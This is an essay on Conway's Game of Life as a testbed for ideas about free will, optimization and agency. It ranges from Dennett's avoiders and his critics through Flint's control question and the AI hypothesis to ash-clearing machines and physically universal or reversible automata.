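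Dennett replies that nobody who seriously investigates what is possible asks whether the same event would recur in exactly the same circumstances. An engineer who wants to know whether a Life machine can stop gliders will vary the glider's path and the debris nearby, because the engineer would learn nothing new from running the identical grid again. This is a good account of how people find out what a machine can do. Fischer grants that broader notions of possibility are often the useful ones, but he denies that this makes the narrower one unimportant to freedom. He also agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, so they disagree about one kind of freedom and how much its loss would matter.

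In *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006), Helen Steward raises a serious objection to Dennett's argument on its most natural reading. Dennett could escape the objection by revising the argument, but the revised version has an intermediate conclusion that looks self-contradictory. To remove the apparent contradiction, he has to explain "could have done otherwise" by comparing possible worlds, and Steward finds that explanation unsatisfactory. *Does Determinism imply Inevitability?* (2023), which defends Dennett, connects the existence of avoiders in Life with a practical form of free will. This goes beyond Dennett's five steps, which concern only avoidability. A thermostat-like machine with no claim to free will could satisfy the first step.

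In his 2003 review for the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor questioned whether Dennett's avoiders really avoid anything. He accused Dennett of "bait and switch", promising free will and delivering something else under the same name. Fodor thought Dennett counted a thing as an agent whenever treating it as one helped an observer predict it. If agency requires only that, the causes of the behaviour don't matter, and it is no surprise that agency can exist in a deterministic world. Fodor objected to Dennett's remark that evolution produces more and more of something that "looks for all the world like avoidance". Determinists already admit that it looks that way, and they worry that the appearance is an illusion.

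Life gives Dennett a partial answer. Anyone can inspect a Life machine and check whether it has a sensor, a channel and a device that compares outcomes. An eater has none of these. Their presence or absence is a fact about the cells, so the difference between avoiding a glider and merely being in its way need not depend on an observer's convenience. This does not establish the freedom Fodor cared about, which Eve had when she bit the apple and which was so complete that even God could not tell what she would do. Fodor thought determinism very likely true and doubted that anyone could have such freedom in a deterministic world. He preferred to say outright that agents are in an important sense not free.

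### Is there a bottom level?

Brincker instead criticizes the toy world itself. Dennett liked that Life has no hidden variables, so that appearance and reality coincide at its bottom level. Brincker objects that this assumes a great deal. The grid, the rule and the shared clock tick are all unexplained, yet Dennett mocks philosophers who explain free choice by an agent that causes things without being caused. Our universe may have no bottom level of this kind. Interactions at every level might depend on some differences and not on others. The usual definitions of determinism rely on the exact state of the world at an instant, and there might then be no such state.

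Brincker takes part of her argument from Dennett's own writing. He notes that digital computers work by absorbing small physical variations, so that slightly different voltages count as the same bit. Machinery therefore produces the crisp on and off states, and Brincker asks why Dennett should expect to find them at the foundation of everything.

Brincker's objection does not undermine the five steps, because Life is deterministic whether or not our world resembles it. The objection matters more for Dennett's claims about people, because his result about deterministic worlds may not apply to us if our universe has no exact states. Brincker offers this as a neglected possibility and does not claim to have a theory of free will.

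Her contrast between Life and a world of agents and vending machines is less convincing. She says that in our world a machine's limited ability to tell coins apart has real effects, whereas only outside viewers recognize the patterns in Life, and their recognition changes nothing on the grid. But a Life machine can contain a detector that responds to gliders on one path and misses those on the next. The detector's limits would affect what happens on the grid, just as a vending machine's limits affect what happens in a shop.

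### Causes and controllers

*Intuition Pumps* (2013) retells the Life example as one short tool among many, introducing it as a "deterministic toy". Dennett follows it with a chapter on rock, paper, scissors, a game in which a predictable player will lose. The emphasis shifts from avoiding harm to dealing with agents who are trying to predict you. A Life machine could protect itself with a pseudorandom sequence, which is fully determined but looks patternless to a rival that cannot work out how it was made.

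Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, develops this into a distinction between causation and control, using the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A Life gun can illustrate the distinction. The gun causes a glider's whole journey but cannot steer it after launch. To control the glider, something would have to track it and correct its course. The starting grid likewise causes everything an avoider does, but it does not track the avoider or correct its course. Dennett concludes that a person's autonomy does not depend on whether determinism is true. The threat to autonomy is another agent who can read that person's thinking well enough to take charge. Keeping one's thinking private is a defence against this, and it does not require absolute unpredictability.

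Life also shows where this distinction is hard to maintain. A programmer can run a grid to the end, see what the avoider does, change a few starting cells and run it again, repeating this until the avoider does what the programmer wants. Nobody intervenes in the final run, so within the grid there is only causation, but the programmer has still got the behaviour he chose by making all his corrections beforehand. Adding the programmer turns Dennett's toy world into the kind of story he distrusts, like those philosophers tell about nefarious neurosurgeons who implant desires in their victims. Fischer complains that Dennett's own stories are simplified in the same way and need just as much care.

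## Optimizers and agents inside Life

A programmer who can edit the starting grid and rerun it as often as he likes can get almost any behaviour out of a Life machine. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint describes systems that reach an outcome without such help, which he calls optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

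One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes √2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves it downhill on (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the answer is the same, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin, the set of guesses that lead to √2, but that is too broad. With the step size in his code, a guess of 10 leads to √2, a guess of 16 overshoots and ends at −√2, and a guess of 23 gets further away at every step. This fits his more general remark that every basin has an edge.

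Flint's definition applies to a whole system and does not require a separate agent inside it. A building crew together with its site and materials counts as an optimizing system, because the crew will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts, though only weakly. A satellite does not, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

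Flint compares optimizing systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. He also compares them by their retargetability, meaning whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a new place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different spot. A tree is somewhere in between, because making it grow leaves of another shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

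### Eaters and guns as test cases

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, made robustness and retargetability exact. They chose Life partly because nothing on the grid marks where an agent stops and its surroundings begin. In a deterministic world, it means nothing to ask what an agent would do elsewhere until somebody specifies how to put it there. They therefore represent the agent as a finite pattern p and its environment as a context c, which is just another Life grid. To place p in c, they overwrite part of c with p and a one-cell margin around it. The result is a new starting grid, c(p). A property P is a set of grids, and C is a set of contexts. Their definition is then:

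*p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches a grid in P.*

The claim gets stronger as C grows and P shrinks. Without some limit on P, the claim can be trivial. If P contains every grid with p in it, then any pattern p is robust in any context, because the run starts in P. Krakovna and Kumar suggest several ways to measure the size of P, such as counting its members or finding the length of its shortest description, but do not settle on one.

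For the eater, P can be a single grid with the eater alone on it. Krakovna and Kumar let C consist of contexts that contain only gliders travelling towards the eater. The gliders must also be on the right path and far enough apart for the eater to recover between them. Under those conditions the eater is robust, although it would hardly qualify as one of Dennett's avoiders.

At first they counted the empty board as an optimizing system because small stray groups of cells die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example after realizing that every finite pattern recovers in this sense from stray groups that die at a distance.

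A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal in the same set of contexts C. One example is a glider gun with four possible goals, each of which is to have a glider in a different quadrant of the board. Rotating the gun switches it from one goal to another. C contains only still lifes that are clear of the gun and its firing path in all four positions.

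A quarter turn is a small change when measured by the length of its description, but it alters a large share of the gun's cells, so it is not the microscopic change Flint had in mind. The gun is also barely robust, since C excludes anything that might block its gliders. Krakovna and Kumar's other example, a computer built in Life, is better. Changing the input on its tape can make it pursue a new goal, such as printing a different answer, and that change is small by any of their measures.

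The computer also shows why they suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If changing a few cells gives a machine a new goal, so will a stray glider that changes the same cells. They leave open how far this trade-off goes. A designer could probably reduce it by storing the goal inside the machine behind a wall of eaters, which could absorb stray gliders during the run without preventing edits made beforehand.

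But walls in Life are as fragile as the other structures Bostrom described. A commenter on their post wrote that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover no matter which single cell was flipped. The commenter imagined a wall that collapses predictably when a glider hits it, triggering machinery that rebuilds it. Even that wall might not survive two gliders a million generations apart. *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025) notes that the same sensitivity hampers attempts to breed Life patterns by artificial selection, since a small change to a seed can greatly alter how it grows.

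### The control question

In 2021 Flint asked how far the influence of a small pattern could reach. Suppose a Life grid has 10^30 rows and columns. A player sets every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in one corner, which holds one in every 10^20 of the grid's cells. The player can't see the rest of the grid, which starts out random. Flint's control question is whether any pattern in the square can make the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after 10^60 generations.

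Flint asks only for a close resemblance to a target that has a short description, because it would be unreasonable to require an exact match. There are 2^(10^40) ways to fill the corner, and for given surroundings each leads to one final grid. Since there are 2^(10^60) possible grids, almost all of them are out of reach. Some grids have no predecessor, so no run can produce them. Even a stable object can be impossible to build if it includes a patch that can only come from a grid already containing that patch. *Unique father problem*, a page of the Life hobbyists' wiki, records such an object with 154 live cells, found in April 2025.

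Flint also had to stop requiring success from every start. Richard Kennaway, a reader, pointed out that the random region might happen to be empty except for a copy of the player's own pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. The grid would then look the same upside down forever, so it could never show a smiley face. Other starts might contain a rival machine built to make a different picture. Flint replied by asking for success in most cases, though he set the threshold at at least 99% of starts in the main text and at least 1% in the appendix. Even the lower figure rules out luck, because random cells would almost never form a face.

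Rivals should be extremely rare. A particular pattern of n cells, on or off, appears at a given place in a random field with probability 1/2^n. A field of A cells should therefore contain at least one copy if n is below log₂ A. For a grid of 10^60 cells, that limit is about 199 cells, enough for any pattern in a 14 by 14 box. A commenter got 399, enough for a 20 by 20 box, by taking 10^60 as the length of the grid's side instead of its total number of cells, which made the grid 10^120 cells. Poundstone's self-reproducing computer needs ten trillion cells. The grid would need a number of cells that takes three trillion digits to write before we could expect one copy of a given design that size.

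### Must a solution be intelligent?

Flint thought an AI might be able to solve the problem. It would collect information with sensors, form hypotheses about its surroundings and act to produce the face. He then proposed the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself must do so through recognizably AI-like "perception, cognition, and action". An exploding star affects a huge region too, so he added that the pattern must be able to arrange the region into an arbitrary simple shape. This condition is close to requiring that the pattern be retargetable.

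Flint also suggested defining AI by this kind of influence. Researchers usually measure intelligence by comparing what an agent observes with what it does, but a pattern spreading across a Life grid may have no clear inputs or outputs. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) shows that one can sometimes recover them. It treats an agent as an automaton running inside a world like Life, and proves that the automaton has a proper agent–environment boundary if the cells bordering it are also its input and output. A commenter raised a separate objection, that Flint's definition would leave out a very intelligent system that didn't want to affect the future much.

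A more damaging objection is that the player may not need intelligence inside the grid. The random region will settle into ash that is statistically the same everywhere, so one method of clearing it should work everywhere. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but the player could then hard-code it into the corner. Flint answered that matter in our universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device that could rearrange the cosmos would seem to need something like AI. He wanted to know why Life would be different, if it is, and said that if simple machines could do the job in our universe too, he would rather study them than intelligence. His reply gives a good reason to keep asking the control question, but it does not defend the hypothesis, which would be false in either case.

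Another reader brought up trees and bacteria, which started small and have reshaped the Earth without thinking. Flint accepted the comparison and saw no difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, which all spread their influence, unlike rocks and armchairs. He had almost called his idea the "life hypothesis". The reader objected that this was a very unusual meaning of "AI". Flint replied that people would call a robot an AI if it gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium does. Perhaps they would, but the hypothesis is then much weaker than it seemed. Bacteria also don't meet Flint's own condition, since they spread without arranging the world into whatever shape somebody has picked.

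One commenter proposed changing the test so that the surroundings could contain regularities the player did not know about in advance. Flint's player knows the rule and knows that the surroundings are random, so a fixed plan might be enough. With the change, the pattern would have to discover the regularities itself, and a solution would be better evidence of intelligence.

### Clearing the ash

A hard-coded sweeper would have to clear ash reliably, a problem Life hobbyists had discussed long before Flint. Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, reported that about 2.8% of the cells in a large field of ash are on, almost regardless of the field's starting density. Dave Greene, who later built the self-copying pattern of 2013, replied that a reliable ash cleaner seemed very unlikely, but he sketched one. From behind a screen of blocks, it would test nearby space one cell at a time with a reaction that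 destroyed most common objects and sent back a signal if the cell was clear. If no signal came, it would start again from the first cell. Nobody had such a reaction, and an eater in the wrong place could absorb the test every time and trap the machine in a loop.

The hobbyist who later raised the sweeper objection with Flint had already tried firing gliders into ash. In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum thread with results up to January 2015, he reports that a glider every 200 or 1,000 generations could cut a narrow path, in some runs 10,000 cells long. Gliders every 30 or 100 generations did not seem to work. He did no statistical tests. At one glider every 200 generations, each further cell of path took about twenty gliders, or 4,000 generations. At that rate a path could cross Flint's grid in about 4 × 10^33 generations, far less than the 10^60 available. The harder problem was widening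 the path. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes seemed at first to work, but further runs showed that it didn't.

Clearing a narrow path is not enough, and one machine would be too slow to clear the whole grid. Flint's grid has as many cells as the player has generations, so a machine clearing cells in turn would have only one generation for each, and it would have to copy itself. A contributor to the thread pointed out that the copying only has to work more than half the time. If a success leaves two machines and a failure destroys the original, a success rate of s turns each machine into 2s machines on average, so the population grows when s is above one half.

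In 2021 a commenter on Flint's post fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to clear a path twenty cells wide through the ash. The collisions made more ash than they removed, and a "stalagmite" grew towards the source of the gliders. Others then found more promising methods. After experiments that October, Greene wrote that the technology for clearing settled ash was not entirely proven but looked much more likely to work than it had a year earlier. He thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow machine to draw the face more than 99% of the time.

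The commenter who discussed fragile patterns with Krakovna and Kumar described how such a machine might spread. Each copy would clear the space around it, build new copies there and separate itself from them with walls of ash, so that one explosion would not set off the rest. A copy that hit something it couldn't handle would blow up, ideally destroying the obstacle too, and a neighbour would replace it. Each copy would also track its coordinates. In Flint's problem, it could use them to look up whether its part of the grid should be light or dark.

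If this worked, it would count heavily against the AI hypothesis. The machine would test its surroundings and respond to the result, as a thermostat does, without needing to form any hypotheses about the world.

Some readers still think the problem is insoluble. A sensor in Life has to touch what it detects, and touching ash usually makes it grow and throw out gliders in unpredictable directions. *Glider destruction*, another page of the hobbyists' wiki, lists as an open question whether some finite object can withstand every possible attack from outside. Such an object would matter to Flint's player only if it were common, and a typical grid would probably not contain one if it took many more than 199 particular cells to produce.

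### Is Life the right world to ask about?

Life can hold a universal computer, but that doesn't settle the control question. In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson imagines a universe of "eggheaded nerds" who can search for counterexamples in number theory but can't build a shelter against a hail of on cells. He discusses a stronger requirement, physical universality, which the physicist Dominik Janzing proposed in 2010. A world is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the cells outside the region will eventually carry out that transformation.

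Life fails this test because it erases information. Suppose two grids differ only in the centre cell of a 5 by 5 square whose other 24 cells are on. The grids become identical after one tick, whatever surrounds the square. In both, the centre and the eight cells around it each have seven or eight on neighbours, so all nine are off in the next generation. The centre cell affects no other cells in that tick. A machine outside the square can therefore never treat the two cases differently, so it could not, for example, swap on and off throughout the square.

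Luke Schaeffer, then Aaronson's student, built the first automaton known to be physically universal. Its particles move diagonally and never disappear. Any finite group of them eventually separates into four clouds, which machinery outside the region can catch. The machinery can then reconstruct the region's original contents, compute the desired result and send new particles back to build it. Aaronson says the construction is extremely sensitive to noise. Some of this sensitivity may be unavoidable, since Janzing and Wocjan (2018) found that physical universality implies a certain instability of information. A goal stored in such an automaton can't be perfectly safe, because outside machinery can rewrite any region.

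Computing power does not guarantee reproduction either. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) construct a one-dimensional automaton that can run any program but cannot support self-replication in any non-trivial sense. Each computing head marks the cells it passes and halts when it reaches another head's marks, so the heads can never pass on the information needed to make a copy. The paper also proves that any automaton able to simulate all others of its dimension can support self-replicators. Life is one of these, so it can support self-replicators, but the theorem does not guarantee that they can survive in ash.

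*Emergent Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about a much smaller version of the player's task. Its experiment keeps Life's rule fixed and adjusts only the starting cells until the grid does simple arithmetic. The paper says Life's universality may not carry over to this set-up, because the methods for entering the input, reading the output and deciding when to stop can exclude the known universal machines.

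The erasure that makes Life fail physical universality helps Flint's player, who has to replace the random region with a face but doesn't need to know what the region contained. The eater erases information in the same way on a small scale when it turns many different starting grids into one.

Altair (2022) argues in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* for moving from Life to rules such as Critters, which never lose information. Our physics appears to be reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation. In Life, objects often vanish, there is no obvious equivalent of energy or momentum, and most collisions destroy both objects. Altair thinks a reversible rule would fix much of this. Under such a rule, two different grids could never lead to the same one, so a collision between two moving objects in empty space would always leave something.

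For the same reason, no pattern under a reversible rule could clear the whole board of gliders the way an eater does. Part of the grid can still reach a small set of target states, but the differences between the starting grids must then be preserved in the rest of the grid.

The control question would be far harder under a reversible rule. Once the player has fixed the corner, there are 2^(10^60 − 10^40) possible starting grids, and they must lead to equally many different final grids. For 99% of those to look like the face, the definition of the face must be loose enough to include nearly that many grids. If a share p of cells is on in the light parts and 1 − p in the dark parts, the binary entropy H(p) would have to be at least 1 − 10^−20. p could then differ from one half by only about six parts in a hundred billion, so even the clearest possible face would look like static.

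Altair, replying to a comment, suggested that no long-term optimization is possible in a reversible world with finitely many states, because such a world visits every accessible state equally often. Another commenter answered that the starting state determines which states are accessible, so the choice of starting state can still affect the long run. On either view, the random surroundings in Flint's version would remain a problem in a reversible world. The surroundings would need to start out orderly, such as a mostly empty grid, so that a machine has somewhere to put the disorder it removes.
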